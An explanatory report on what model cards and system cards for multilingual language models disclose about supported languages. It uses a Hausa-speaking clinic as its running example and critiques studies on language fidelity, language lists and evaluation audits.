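# What release documentation for multilingual language models should disclose

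## What is release documentation, and what change is proposed?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting which words are likely to come next. Companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic build these models and sell access to them. When they release a new model, they also publish documents describing it, called release documentation. These are usually a model card or system card, along with guidance for developers and sometimes a longer technical report. Outsiders rarely see a model's training data or full internal test results, so this documentation is often the main evidence a buyer or regulator has before trying the model.

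Providers often advertise that a model works in many languages, but listing those languages is not standard practice, as Peppin, Kreutzer and colleagues (2025), researchers at the AI company Cohere and its research arm Cohere Labs, observed in *The Multilingual Divide and Its Impact on Global AI Safety*. They and others have since proposed that providers name the languages each model supports and publish test results for each language.

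A clinic in northern Nigeria might want a model to answer patients' messages and draft instructions for taking medicines. Most of its patients speak Hausa, a language with about 94 million speakers, mainly in Nigeria and Niger. The sales page for one model advertises support for more than 100 languages. Whether that support would help the clinic depends on how models learn languages and how developers test them.

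### Why one model handles languages unequally

A language model learns its languages from the text it is trained on. Developers first train it to predict words in a large collection of text, much of it from the web, and then train it further on examples of instructions and good answers. Both collections lean towards English. In mid-August 2026, English was the content language of 49.5% of websites, Spanish of 6.0% and German of 5.9%, according to W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* (2026). These figures are only a rough guide to what goes into a model, because they count sites rather than words and developers filter web text before training on it. To address the imbalance in its own collection, Common Crawl, a non-profit whose free copies of the web many developers use, started a project in December 2024 that asks speakers of other languages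 to submit web addresses. The instruction examples are even more skewed towards English, and Peppin and colleagues describe them as almost entirely English-focused.

A model can therefore pick up some Hausa without anyone having planned it, because its training data happened to include some. Mukherjee, Meng and Anastasopoulos (2026), in *Lost in the Tower of Babel*, call this "incidental multilingualism", meaning that the ability to handle many languages arises as a side effect of training on massive, uneven web text. They contrast it with "multilingualism by design", in which a developer sets goals for each language and chooses data and tests to meet them. A list of supported languages is harder to produce than it sounds, partly because a provider that never chose its languages has no existing list to publish.

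Models would perform far worse in their weaker languages without cross-lingual transfer, which *Are Multilingual Models Improving?* (Bajpai, Briakou and colleagues, 2026) defines as a model's ability to carry capabilities over from well-represented languages to under-represented ones. Training text cannot repeat every piece of information in every language, so a model has to generalise across them, which is the premise of *Rethinking Cross-lingual Gaps from a Statistical Viewpoint* (2025). For example, advice on a malaria drug may appear on thousands of English pages in the training text but on hardly any Hausa ones, and a model that can still answer a Hausa question about the drug does so through transfer.

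Transfer is incomplete, and its strength is separate from the model's overall quality. Suppose (the figures are invented) that a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly in English and 72 of the same questions in Hausa, so it carries over four-fifths of its English performance. Its successor gets 95 right in English and 76 in Hausa. The Hausa score has risen and the gap has widened from 18 questions to 19, but the share carried over is still four-fifths. This is why Bajpai and colleagues argue that neither a rising score nor a changing gap is a reliable measure of transfer. By their own measure, transfer has improved over time, though large differences between languages remain. The clinic only needs to know how many of the Hausa answers are right, and it can't get that number from an English score.

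Researchers call a language low-resource when little digital text exists in it for training or testing models. Such a language can still have many speakers. Hausa has 58 million first-language speakers and another 36 million second-language speakers, yet researchers commonly class it as low-resource, so *Multilingual Large Language Models do not comprehend all natural languages* (2026) is wrong to equate low-resource languages with those of smaller linguistic communities. Peppin and colleagues attribute the mismatch to history, above all to who has had access to technology and the means to build data in their own language. They write that easily available data covers only around 1,500 of the more than 7,000 languages spoken today. The shortage can also reinforce itself, because developers increasingly train models on text that other models wrote, and models write best in languages that already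 have plenty of text.

Developers mostly measure what a model can do in a given language with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Scores are comparable because every model is given the same set. Multilingual benchmarks pose their tasks in several languages, and Uppadhyay, Beniwal and colleagues (2026), in *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World*, call them the primary instrument for assessing whether models generalise beyond English. Many languages have no benchmark. Where one exists, providers may publish only an aggregate score, which is an average over several languages. A model that scores 90 in each of nine languages and 40 in Hausa has an aggregate score of 85, and a reader who sees only the 85 has no reason to suspect that the model does poorly in Hausa.

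### From model cards to system cards

Model cards were first proposed to address much the same problem with a different kind of model. Joy Buolamwini, then a graduate student at the MIT Media Lab, found that commercial face recognition systems failed to detect her face. She and her collaborators later showed that such systems made disproportionate errors on darker-skinned women. Any documentation that companies supplied at the time gave users little chance of anticipating this. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu et al., 2018) proposed that every released model come with a one- to two-page record in nine sections: model details, intended use, factors, metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats and recommendations.

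The proposal's central demand is for "disaggregated" results, meaning results broken down by group and, where it matters, by combinations of groups, such as age and sex together. Mitchell and colleagues pointed to medicine, where drug trials with only male participants had led to overdoses in women. In 1998, the US Food and Drug Administration had required trial results to be broken down by groups such as age, race and gender. Mitchell and colleagues also asked for confidence intervals, which show how far a score might be off by chance. These help readers compare groups, since a result from a small test deserves less trust than one from a large test.

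"Model Cards for Model Reporting" gives two worked examples, a detector of smiling faces and a classifier of toxic comments. Neither includes a breakdown by language, but the format could easily accommodate one. In the "factors" section, developers list everything likely to affect performance, list what they tested, and explain any difference between the two. A provider that did this for languages, and marketed its model in Nigeria without testing it in Hausa, would have to disclose that gap. Unsupported languages would belong in the section on intended use, under out-of-scope uses.

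The card also records the model's date and version, because performance can change between versions. Mitchell and colleagues compared results for the first and fifth versions of the toxicity classifier. The first performed badly on text containing terms such as "gay" and "lesbian", while the fifth was much more even. The old card would have misrepresented the new model, so they wanted an updated card with each release. They acknowledged that a card's accuracy depends on the integrity of whoever writes it, and thought standardisation was unlikely to rule out misleading presentation soon, whether deliberate or not. They recommended third-party audits as a complement.

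Model cards are also limited because people usually use a model as part of a product, alongside other models, filters and rules. Meta's *System Cards, a new resource for understanding how AI systems work* (2022) gives the example of image classifiers, which can be part of a system that flags harmful content or one that recommends posts, with different consequences for users. *System-Level Transparency of Machine Learning* (Alsallakh, Cheema and colleagues, 2022) therefore proposed "system cards" that describe a system's components and how they interact. Meta's pilot card explained how Instagram ranks the posts in a user's feed, and the company hoped non-experts could follow it.

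The term soon acquired a narrower use. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, published in March 2023, still covers the whole system, including use policies, access controls and monitoring for abuse, but focuses on safety. It describes the harms the model might contribute to, the work of more than 50 experts OpenAI engaged to look for them, and the measures that followed. OpenAI acknowledged that these experts typically had ties to English-speaking, Western countries, which is a reason to be cautious about treating the results as evidence for other languages.

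Today a system card is normally a long document centred on safety testing, and shorter documents exist alongside it. Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* (2026) summarises each Claude model and refers readers to the full system card for the capability tests and the complete published safety results. Google's *Explore a model card* groups the usual contents of a model card under model summary, usage and limitations, implementation, and evaluation. The boundary between system cards and model cards is loose, but for languages both the model and the finished product matter. A model may handle Hausa tolerably while the finished product's message filter misses a dangerous request written in Hausa, and test results for the model alone would not show that.

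### What "supports 100+ languages" leaves out

The clinic cannot tell from the number whether Hausa is among the hundred languages. Even if the provider confirms that it is, the clinic still doesn't know which script is supported. People write Hausa in both a Latin alphabet (Boko) and Arabic script (Ajami), and a model that handles one may do poorly with the other. The number also doesn't distinguish between tasks. Understanding a patient's question is easier than writing a correct and natural reply, and a test of general knowledge is weak evidence of how well a model handles instructions for taking tablets. Mukherjee and colleagues object to the phrase because it groups together different abilities, when a model may have some and lack others. They add that organisations in healthcare, education and legal assistance often justify deployment with such broad claims when they should have evidence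 about the specific task.

The claim gives no information about safety. A patient may write in Hausa about having taken too many tablets, or about wanting to die, and the clinic would want to know whether anyone has tested the model's response to such messages in that language. A wrong answer can still be well written, which makes it harder to notice, and a manager who does not read Hausa cannot spot it. The price is also uncertain, because providers usually charge by the token, a small fragment of text, and Peppin and colleagues note that some languages need more tokens than English for the same content. If there is no date or version, the clinic cannot be sure the claim applies to the model it will be using next month.

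### The proposals of 2025 and 2026

Peppin and colleagues advised policymakers to encourage providers to "articulate the coverage of languages served by each model family". For example, they suggested that providers list the supported languages and the performance in each in a technical or evaluation report. This example appears in the paper's opening summary, but the list of recommendations at the end includes coverage but not performance. A companion recommendation calls for studies of how far published safety work extends to different languages. They argue that reporting this information about each model would let researchers compare models more fairly and let governments run their own tests on any model whose provider had declared support for the relevant language. Cohere sells multilingual models and may expect to do well in such comparisons, but the comparisons would still be useful.

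A year later Mukherjee and colleagues, three computer scientists at George Mason University, addressed the demand directly to providers and made it more specific. They wrote that, at release, providers should publish "versioned supported-language lists, together with language-level evaluation cards" containing both quality and safety metrics, instead of headline claims. They also said providers should document how refusal policies vary by language, so that users know when the provider considers support inadequate and when the model should decline to answer.

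A versioned language list is a dated list of the languages that one version of a model supports, with a record of changes. The clinic could use it to check whether Hausa is listed for the version it is buying and, later, whether an update has removed it. A language-level evaluation card makes a separate record of the breakdown that Mitchell and colleagues wanted, giving the quality and safety results of one model version in one language. The clinic could read only the Hausa card.

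The refusal policy covers languages in which the model is not good enough. Mukherjee and colleagues propose that the model decline openly and then offer a way forward, such as switching to a better-supported language, asking for clarification or referring the user to a person. An offer to continue in English is of little use to a patient who reads only Hausa, who would be much better served by a nurse's telephone number. Mukherjee and colleagues regard refusal as a way to reduce harm and say that it does not fully substitute for competence in the language.

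The later proposal is stricter than the earlier one in ways that would matter to the clinic. A model family can contain large and small models of several generations, and a statement about the family may be true of its most expensive model but not of the small one the clinic can afford. A list tied to a specific version avoids this problem. The later proposal would also put safety results on the same card as quality results, whereas the Cohere recommendations leave it to separate studies to determine which languages safety work covers. It also includes a refusal policy, which has no counterpart in the 2025 recommendations.

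Neither text is a specification. Mukherjee and colleagues describe their scheme in a few paragraphs of a position paper. They do not provide a template for the card, choose tests or set a minimum score for a language to count as supported. They concede that the boundaries between languages are never clear cut and that providers will have to make hard decisions about particular cases, and they ask providers to at least be open about how they made those decisions.

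## What does it mean to say that a model supports a language?

A provider has to decide what counts as support before it can list the languages a model supports. Support can mean at least five things: the training data includes the language, the provider names it in the model's documentation, the model names it when a user asks which languages it handles, the model can write in it, or the model is reliable in it on real tasks. The last sense is the one that matters to the clinic in northern Nigeria.

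A model can meet some of these conditions and fail others. *Evaluating the Elementary Multilingual Capabilities of Large Language Models with MultiQ* (Holtermann, Röttger and colleagues, 2024) tested six open models on 200 simple questions in each of 137 languages. The developer of one of them, Mistral 7B, had stated that it worked only in English. Yet it answered in the language of the question 62.3% of the time, the highest rate of the six and slightly above that of Mixtral, a model from the same company with five listed languages. Mistral 7B had evidently picked up other languages in training. But only 15.4% of its answers were correct, the lowest score of the six, compared with 33.8% for Mixtral.

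In the sense closest to the proposal, a model supports a language if its provider includes that language in a published list. *One Model, Many Morals* (Farid, Lin and colleagues, 2025) records eight named languages, including Hindi and Thai, for Meta's Llama 3 models. Mukherjee and colleagues therefore go too far, at least for Meta, when they say in a footnote that no major provider publishes such a list. Such a list still doesn't show what the model can do in each language.

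### Understanding and writing

Mukherjee and colleagues use Mirandese, a small Romance language of north-eastern Portugal, to show why one entry per language may not be enough. A model that is very good at Spanish and Portuguese might follow an instruction in Mirandese, because the languages are so close, but write it badly. An entry for Mirandese would then be accurate for someone who wants Mirandese letters summarised in Portuguese, but would mislead someone who wants a school text written in Mirandese. Mukherjee and colleagues leave open whether such a language belongs on the list of supported languages.

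Even within writing, a model can get the content right and the language wrong. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) tested models on turning structured facts into text, with another language model grading the results. In Upper Sorbian, a Slavic language of eastern Germany, large models averaged 4.85 for faithfulness to the facts but only 3.53 for fluency, a gap of 1.32 points compared with 0.54 in English. A provider that tested only factual accuracy would have missed most of the problem.

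### Language fidelity

Researchers measure how well a model can write in a given language by its language fidelity, the share of its answers that are in the language requested. Holtermann and colleagues measured this separately from accuracy, since an answer can meet one standard without meeting the other. The usual tool is a language identifier, a program that detects which language a text is written in.

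Models also mix languages within one answer, so the measure needs a rule for what passes. Marchisio, Ko and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs*, distinguished answers wholly in the wrong language, answers with some wrong lines, and answers with stray foreign words. Their benchmark uses two main rates:

- Line-level pass rate = answers with no line in the wrong language ÷ all answers
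- Word-level pass rate = answers with no stray foreign word ÷ answers that passed the line check

Suppose that 10 of 100 Arabic answers contain an English line, and that 9 of the remaining 90 contain a stray English word. Then 90% of all the answers pass the line check and 90% of those pass the word check, but only 81 answers are entirely in Arabic. The result also depends on whether answers or lines are counted. When the researchers asked Llama 3 70B in English to write in another language, only 30.3% of its answers passed the line check, although 53.4% of its lines were in the right language. A provider could report either figure as the model's language fidelity.

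How reliably a model writes in the requested language also depends on the task. *Mining Large Language Models for Low-Resource Language Data* (2026) gives results for Hausa and for Fongbe, a language spoken mainly in Benin. When asked for Fongbe, Google's Gemini used it in all the texts it wrote under set constraints but in only 12% of its dialogue texts. In Hausa, Gemini scored 100% under constraints, 76% in dialogue and 89% on average across all tasks, while OpenAI's GPT-4o Mini scored 100% on every task. The clinic would need the dialogue figure because its patients would be holding conversations.

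### What five models claimed

Mukherjee and colleagues tested how far the different senses of support agree in five models: OpenAI's GPT-5.4, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 397B. They asked each model to list the languages it supports, using 20 English phrasings of the request. Some were direct questions, and others gave a reason, such as needing the list for procurement. They then asked the model to write a sentence in every language on each list. They ran the sentences through GlotLID, a language identifier that covers more than 1,600 languages, and counted a language as confirmed if GlotLID identified the sentence as being in that language.

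| Model | Languages listed at least once | Listed every time | Confirmed at least once | Confirmed every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 187 | 28 | 134 | 25 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 187 | 38 | 140 | 33 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 18 | 9 | 17 | 9 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 183 | 1 | 134 | 1 |
| Qwen 3.5 397B | 41 | 7 | 35 | 7 |

Across all 20 phrasings, the claimed lists ranged from 18 languages for Gemini to 187 for GPT-5.4 and Claude. Llama's replies varied most. It listed 183 languages in response to one phrasing and only one in response to another, and English was the only language it listed every time.

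The "every time" columns count only the languages that appear in all of a model's lists, so the count can't exceed the length of the shortest list, and one short reply is enough to make it low. Llama returned a list of one language, which limited its count to one at most, whatever the other 19 replies contained. The figures show that a user can get a very different list by rewording the question, but not that most of the lists were poor.

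Smaller models did worse. For three of them, including Claude Haiku 4.5, no language appeared every time, partly because the researchers could not extract a list from some replies.

The researchers also asked each model whether it could write or speak each language they had confirmed for it, and separately gave it a sentence in that language to identify. GPT-5.4 answered yes for 99.5% of its languages but identified only 58.3% of them correctly. Part of that shortfall may come from the question, which asked for a standard two-letter language code. Many smaller languages, such as Asturian, don't have one.

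### What the models could do

The second half of the study covered 203 languages. The models wrote short stories, held conversations with a language learner, translated into and out of English, and wrote Python programs from instructions in each language. Another test, of long-form writing, covered 141 of them.

The models attempted most tasks more than 94% of the time, and often more than 98%, but were correct much less often. On the programming task, for example, 87% to 99.5% of the programs were valid Python, depending on the model, but only 59% to 86% followed the instructions. Mukherjee and colleagues conclude that the models usually fail by giving a wrong answer rather than by refusing, which leaves the user with no warning that support is weak.

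That conclusion is probably right, but the comparison makes the problem look somewhat worse than it is. The printed prompts for stories and translations give the model the option of replying that it cannot perform the task. The prompts for conversations and programs do not, and the programming prompt instructs the model to return only code. Some of the programs would presumably also have failed with English instructions.

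GPT-5.4 did best in translation and Claude in programming. In long-form writing, the models differed most in the languages with the least digital text, where Gemini kept to the requested language in 89.3% of texts and GPT-5.4 in 73.9%. Gemini had listed at most 18 languages and GPT-5.4 up to 187, so a buyer who relied on the models' own claims would have chosen the wrong one for this task.

In a small demonstration, seven copies of a model, each playing a different expert, answered general-knowledge questions together. They were 75.0% accurate when all worked in English and 67.5% accurate when each used a different language. The copies also rated one another's answers, and those working in Quechua and isiZulu received much lower ratings from nearly all the others. The researchers acknowledge that the experiment cannot separate poor understanding from poor coordination, but it suggests that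 results for single languages may not predict how a model performs when a task mixes them.

### How far to trust the study

Nearly all the fidelity results depend on GlotLID. Mukherjee and colleagues checked it on 2,010 samples whose language was known, covering 201 languages. It gave exactly the expected label for 81.4% of them and reached no decision on 9.1%, which suggests that even flawless text would score well below 100%. GlotLID did no worse on the least-resourced languages in the long-form test, where it labelled 90.0% of the samples correctly, so its errors are unlikely to explain why models did worse there. Gemini's score of 89.3% is about what GlotLID would give genuine text.

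GlotLID has had mixed results in outside tests. *CommonLID* (Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues, 2026) compared eight language identifiers using F1, a score that falls with both missed and false identifications. For the languages it covers, GlotLID scored 96.5 out of 100 on clean, professionally translated text but 68.6 on web text that speakers labelled by hand. A chatbot's answers are probably closer to edited text than to the average web page. But GlotLID learned many rarer languages mainly from Bible translations, so it may do less well on everyday conversation in them.

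Models often answer in a larger language closely related to the one requested. Holtermann and colleagues found them answering Javanese questions in Indonesian, Bhojpuri ones in Hindi and Luxembourgish ones in German. A language identifier that confuses closely related languages could miss these failures or report ones that never happened. *OpenLID-v3* (2026) recommends that tests of identifiers include material made specifically for such languages, even when overall scores are high.

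Some apparent failures may come from how languages are labelled. Claude's confirmed list omits Albanian, yet Claude correctly translated an Albanian sentence. Albanian has one code for the language as a whole and others for its main varieties, so mismatched codes could have removed it from the list. If so, part of the drop from 187 claimed languages to 140 confirmed ones reflects the labelling system rather than the model. The check was also a poor measure of quality, because a clumsy or meaningless sentence in Hausa would still count as Hausa.

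The prompts are a second source of error. The researchers used a translation model to put their instructions into 202 languages, and the translations into languages with little digital text scored lower on an automatic quality check. In the published examples, the instruction in an Acehnese test is in Indonesian, with only the sentence to be translated in Acehnese, and the instruction in a Bugis test is in English. The offer to decline was part of the translated text, so a bad translation could also have made it harder for a model to refuse. Still, in low-resource languages the quality of the prompts correlated only weakly with success, at most 0.34, where 1 is a perfect correlation. The long-form prompts were much more reliable, and closely matched the originals when translated back into English. The gap between well-resourced and low-resource languages in long-form writing is therefore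 the study's best-supported result.

The list a model generates when asked which languages it supports is the weakest evidence of support. A model can generate this list like any other text, without a stored record of its languages, and its training data may well include descriptions of other models. Mukherjee and colleagues could not score the lists directly because the providers' documentation gave no complete list to compare them with, so they had the models write sentences instead. The lists do show that a user cannot reliably find out what a model supports by asking it. However, they are poor evidence of what the model can do, as Gemini's short list shows, and they are no substitute for a provider's statement, which a buyer can at least hold the company to.

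The study also presents several contradictions between what models said and what they did, but some are not real. Qwen said it could not write or speak Asturian, then correctly translated an Asturian sentence into English, which requires reading Asturian, not writing it. In another case, GPT-5.4 was asked whether it could write or speak "Q34057", a database identifier that had replaced the language's name in the prompt, and the study treated its answer as a denial that it knew Tagalog.

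### Forty million wrong-language replies a day

Mukherjee and colleagues estimate that ChatGPT replies in the wrong language more than 40 million times a day. They base this on its more than 2 billion daily queries and on the scores of leading models such as GPT-4o, which they put at between 96% and 98% on the benchmark of Marchisio and colleagues. The 40 million figure is 2% of 2 billion.

The traffic figure is reasonable and may be low, since United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT* puts the total at over 2.5 billion messages a day by mid-2025. The error rate is harder to defend, because Marchisio and colleagues report two average line-level pass rates for GPT-4o, and neither is between 96% and 98%. GPT-4o scored 98.9% when users wrote in the language they wanted the reply in, and 92.4% when they asked in English for text in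 another language. For English questions with English answers, it scored 100%.

English matters here because it makes up so much of the traffic. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* reports that over half of ChatGPT's active users mainly use another language. That leaves a large share who mainly use English and would rarely meet this problem. If half of 2.5 billion daily messages are in other languages, and the replies fail at GPT-4o's average rate for the 14 other languages in the benchmark (about 1.2%), roughly 15 million replies would fail each day.

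That figure is also uncertain. The benchmark covers 15 widely used languages and not Hausa, and failures are probably more common in languages with less training data. Requests in English for text in another language would also add to the total. But later models may do better than GPT-4o, which dates from 2024. *Language Confusion Gate* (2025) found misplaced Latin letters in 0.67% of GPT-5-Chat's answers and misplaced Chinese or Japanese characters in 0.57%, although this check misses answers that use the right script but the wrong language. Many of the failures are also partial, since one wrong line fails an otherwise good answer. Millions of faulty replies a day is a plausible estimate, but nobody has measured the 40 million.

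### Documented languages and moral reasoning

A model can do badly in a language that its provider's documentation names. Farid and colleagues gave moral dilemmas to 13 open models in six languages. Three of their four sources were translated, but in the fourth, UniMoral, speakers of each language supplied both the dilemmas and the judgements, so translation errors cannot explain the results. The score is again F1, here on a scale from 0 to 1, and measures how well a model's choices match those of the human majority. The models averaged 0.75 in English, 0.63 in Spanish, 0.62 in Chinese, 0.57 in Russian, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi.

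They report that the documented coverage of Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 models includes all six languages, but the largest one they tested scored 0.90 in both English and Arabic and only 0.34 in Hindi. The documentation for Llama 3.1 8B lists Spanish but not Arabic, yet the model scored 0.47 in Spanish and 0.90 in Arabic. They conclude that documented coverage does not imply comparable reliability.

The conclusion holds, though the size of the gaps is uncertain. UniMoral contributed only 194 dilemmas per language, and these differ between languages, so some sets may be harder than others. The pattern also has exceptions, such as Llama 3.3 70B, which scored between 0.67 and 0.76 in all six languages. Google's largest Gemma 4 model scored a suspiciously low 0.13 in Arabic and Hindi, well below what guessing between two options would give. The models had to reply in a strict format, so some low scores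 may reflect answers that the researchers' software could not read. A developer building a product in Hindi would still want to know about such failures, but they are weak evidence about moral reasoning.

### A working definition

Mukherjee and colleagues recommend reporting at least three things separately: declared support, stable support (the languages a model still names when the question is reworded) and support shown on particular tasks. The third is the most useful to a buyer, and it can be defined more precisely. A model version supports a language for a named task and direction (reading the language, writing it, or both) if its results on a stated test in that language meet a stated threshold.

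Under this definition, a provider could list Mirandese for reading but not for writing. The claim "supports Hausa" would be incomplete. The clinic could instead look for a claim that a particular version of the model answers patients' questions about medicines in Hausa, in the Latin alphabet, and that at least 95% of its answers are both in Hausa and correct according to Hausa-speaking clinicians. The 95% is only an example, and a tourist guide could accept less. Any threshold should apply to answers that meet both conditions, because if 95 of 100 answers are in Hausa and 90 are correct, as few as 85 could be both.

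## What do model cards and system cards say about languages now?

A buyer who wanted to apply that definition would need documents that name a task, a test and a result for each language, and few providers publish them. Alongside their audit of multilingual benchmarks, Uppadhyay and colleagues examined the technical reports, model cards and blog posts for 23 models released between 2024 and 2026. Fifteen were open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and run. The other eight were closed models, which customers can use only as a service. A release earned one point for each "yes" to five questions:

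- Does the developer disclose the mix of languages in the training data?
- Does it report any multilingual test?
- Does it list the languages it tested?
- Does it name a method for detecting contamination, meaning test questions, or translations of them, that were already in the training data?
- Does it report what that method found?

The 23 releases scored an average of 1.87 out of 5. Open-weight releases averaged 2.47 and closed ones 0.75. Eight releases (35%) reported no multilingual test, and 20 reported no contamination analysis.

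Part of the gap between open and closed models comes from the question about training data, which nine of the 15 open-weight developers and none of the closed ones answered. Without that question, open-weight releases would still average more, at about 1.9 of the remaining four points compared with 0.75 for closed ones.

The third question matters more to a buyer. Eleven open-weight releases listed the languages they tested, but only one closed release did. The published averages imply that about five closed releases reported a multilingual test result, so most of those did not list the languages tested.

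Uppadhyay and colleagues looked at safety separately from the five questions. Only four of the 23 releases reported a multilingual safety evaluation: Cohere's Tiny Aya and Command A, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The other developers either tested safety only in English or reported no safety tests.

### What the scores miss

None of the five questions covers scores in each language, safety results, dates or model versions. A release that lists five tested languages gets the same point as one that lists a hundred, and a single average over 15 languages counts as a multilingual test. Two of the five points are for contamination, so a provider that had not checked for it could publish a full set of language-level evaluation cards and still score no more than 3.

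The scoring can also be generous. Uppadhyay and colleagues credit three developers with contamination testing: Meta for Llama 3, Google for Gemma and OpenAI for GPT-OSS. They record Gemma's method as "quality reweighting", which sounds more like a way to choose training data than to find leaked test questions. They also note that all three methods were designed for English benchmarks, so the methods could miss translated test questions.

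Yes-or-no answers leave out useful detail about two of the audited models. Sarvam, an Indian model, was trained on 22 Indian languages, but its reported results appear to come mainly from one new test graded by a language model. Kimi K2.5's developers describe the Chinese model as "very English centric". This statement earns no points in the audit, although it would be useful to the clinic in Nigeria.

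Even when developers report results, a buyer can rarely compare two models, because the three most popular multilingual tests each appear in only four of the 23 releases. Developers almost never cite tests written by speakers of the languages, such as AfroBench, which covers African languages.

The audit may also miss some disclosures, because it did not cover developer documentation. Anthropic publishes its main table of results by language there.

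Uppadhyay and colleagues conclude that the industry needs a "standardized multilingual evaluation card" that would disclose which datasets a developer used in each language and account for contamination. It overlaps with the card that Mukherjee and colleagues proposed, which would put quality and safety results side by side, but the Uppadhyay card is mainly a record of tests.

### Documents from autumn 2026

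Newer models are already replacing those in the audit, and three recent documents show how much practice still varies. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is the safety document for a closed model released on 3 September. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (Abtahizadeh, Aghamelu and colleagues, 2026) is Meta's technical report, dated 26 October, on an open-weight model small enough to run on a powerful personal computer. The November 2026 version of Anthropic's developer page *Multilingual support* covers four models, including Claude Fable 5.2, the company's strongest public model. The table adds Cohere's Tiny Aya from the audit for comparison.

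| Document or model | Date | Languages named | Quality results by language | Safety results by language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra system card (opening safety overview) | September 2026 | None | None | None |
| *Muse Glimmer 30B* | October 2026 | 137 language varieties in two tiers | Multi-step tasks in 10 languages and English | None in the safety chapter |
| Anthropic, developer page | November 2026 | The 15 tested languages, including English | One knowledge test, relative to English | None |
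| Cohere's Tiny Aya, as audited by Uppadhyay and colleagues | February 2026 | 23 to 70 tested, across the Aya family | Multilingual tests reported | Multilingual safety evaluation reported |

OpenAI opens its card with the seven things it considers most important about the safety of the launch. They include the model's hacking ability, its resistance to manipulation and its handling of high-risk conversations, but not how safely it behaves in different languages. For its main safety test, OpenAI used "conversations representative of challenging examples from production data". This sample may well contain many languages, but OpenAI does not give the share of each, and the model's overall score could improve while it still performs poorly in Hausa.

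OpenAI also ran this test on the model alone, without the additional safeguards in its products. So even with a Hausa result from the same test, the clinic still wouldn't know how well the message filter works in Hausa.

The card does include a dated record of changes, which a versioned language list would also need. In the four weeks after release, OpenAI used it to record a correction to the model's health scores, clarifications about its alignment tests, and new appendices on two related models and a product built on Astra. OpenAI also warns that its comparison figures for older models may come from later versions than the ones it first tested, so the same model name can have different scores in different cards.

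A mention of multilingual testing can be too general to help. The summary of Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 lists "multilingual" among the areas Anthropic tested, along with healthcare and software engineering. The clinic could not tell from the summary alone whether any of those tests were in Hausa.

### Meta's list of 137 language varieties

Meta publishes something close to the supported-language list that Mukherjee and colleagues asked for in an appendix to *Muse Glimmer 30B*. Each entry has a code for the language and its script, and some also have a code for a regional variety. Brazilian and European Portuguese have separate entries, as do Hindi in Devanagari and Hindi in Latin script. Hausa appears once, in Latin script, so the clinic would know that the entry covers Boko and that Meta makes no claim about Ajami.

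Meta also explains how a language gets onto the list. It had the model translate texts into and out of English and scored the results with chrF++, which rates a translation from 0 to 100 based on the short runs of letters and words it shares with a human translation. A language counts as "strong" if the model scores at least 50 in both directions on at least one of three translation benchmarks, and as "usable" if it scores between 40 and 49. Meta puts 88 varieties in the strong tier and 49, including Hausa, in the usable one.

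A published rule lets outsiders check the list, but this one oddly excludes Chinese, Japanese and Korean. The model scores above 56 when translating from them into English but only 34 to 37 in the other direction, partly because chrF++ penalises languages that do not put spaces between words or that pack a whole syllable into each character. On a test of knowledge and reasoning, the model does about as well in these three as in languages from the strong tier. Meta says it does not take their absence to mean a lack of support, but it applied the rule strictly anyway. English is missing too, presumably because it cannot be scored on translation into and out of itself.

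Meta seems to have lost track of the omissions. Elsewhere in the appendix, it reports a test in ten languages, including the omitted Chinese and Japanese, and states that all ten are in its strong tier.

Meta also describes the model's language coverage differently across the report. It writes in the introduction that the model supports about 140 languages, in the conclusion that it covers over a hundred language varieties, and in the appendix that it supports 137. The last figure counts French, Spanish, Portuguese and Catalan twice, because Meta lists two varieties of each. Counting this way is reasonable in a list of varieties, but a reader of the introduction would take the figure there as a count of languages.

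#### Translation as a test of support

The more serious weakness is that the tiers depend on translation alone. Meta concedes that "translation quality is a poor predictor of agentic readiness", meaning readiness to carry out multi-step tasks with software tools. The ten-language test measured this directly by having the model find information and act in simulated email, calendar and shopping apps, with both the request and the apps' contents in the language being tested. The model completed 73.7% of the tasks in English, 65.9% in German, 53.6% in Hindi and 50.0% in Japanese. Although Hindi is in the strong tier, the model's completion rate was about 20 percentage points lower in Hindi than in English.

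For Hausa, the clinic would learn only that the model's translation falls between 40 and 49 on Meta's scale. That is some evidence that the model can read and write the language, but little evidence that it can advise a patient. One of Meta's broader tests measured reading comprehension in 122 language varieties, but the report gives only the average score, 87.8%.

Another of Meta's averages shows how such a figure can hide a weakness in one language. On MMLU-ProX, the test of knowledge and reasoning, Muse Glimmer averaged 80.1 across 29 languages and Qwen3.6 27B, a model of similar size from Alibaba, averaged 80.5. Meta then recalculated the averages without Wolof, a West African language for which it says Muse Glimmer "currently lacks sufficient coverage", and Muse Glimmer came out ahead, with 81.5 to Qwen's 81.1.

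The two sets of averages are enough to estimate the missing scores. If all 29 languages count equally, the total for all of them minus the total for the other 28 gives the score for Wolof:

- Muse Glimmer: 29 × 80.1 − 28 × 81.5 ≈ 41
- Qwen3.6 27B: 29 × 80.5 − 28 × 81.1 ≈ 64

Rounding in the published averages could move either figure by about three points, but the two models still appear to be more than 15 points apart in Wolof, while their overall averages differ by 0.4. Meta was right to leave Wolof off its list of supported languages, and a Wolof speaker would have good reason to choose the other model over Meta's.

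Meta gives no safety results by language. It describes training the model to refuse harmful requests, protect private information and resist malicious instructions hidden in web pages or emails, and it reports tests of the last two. A developer could rely on the language list to move from English to Hausa without learning whether the model still refuses harmful requests in Hausa.

### Anthropic's language table and its history

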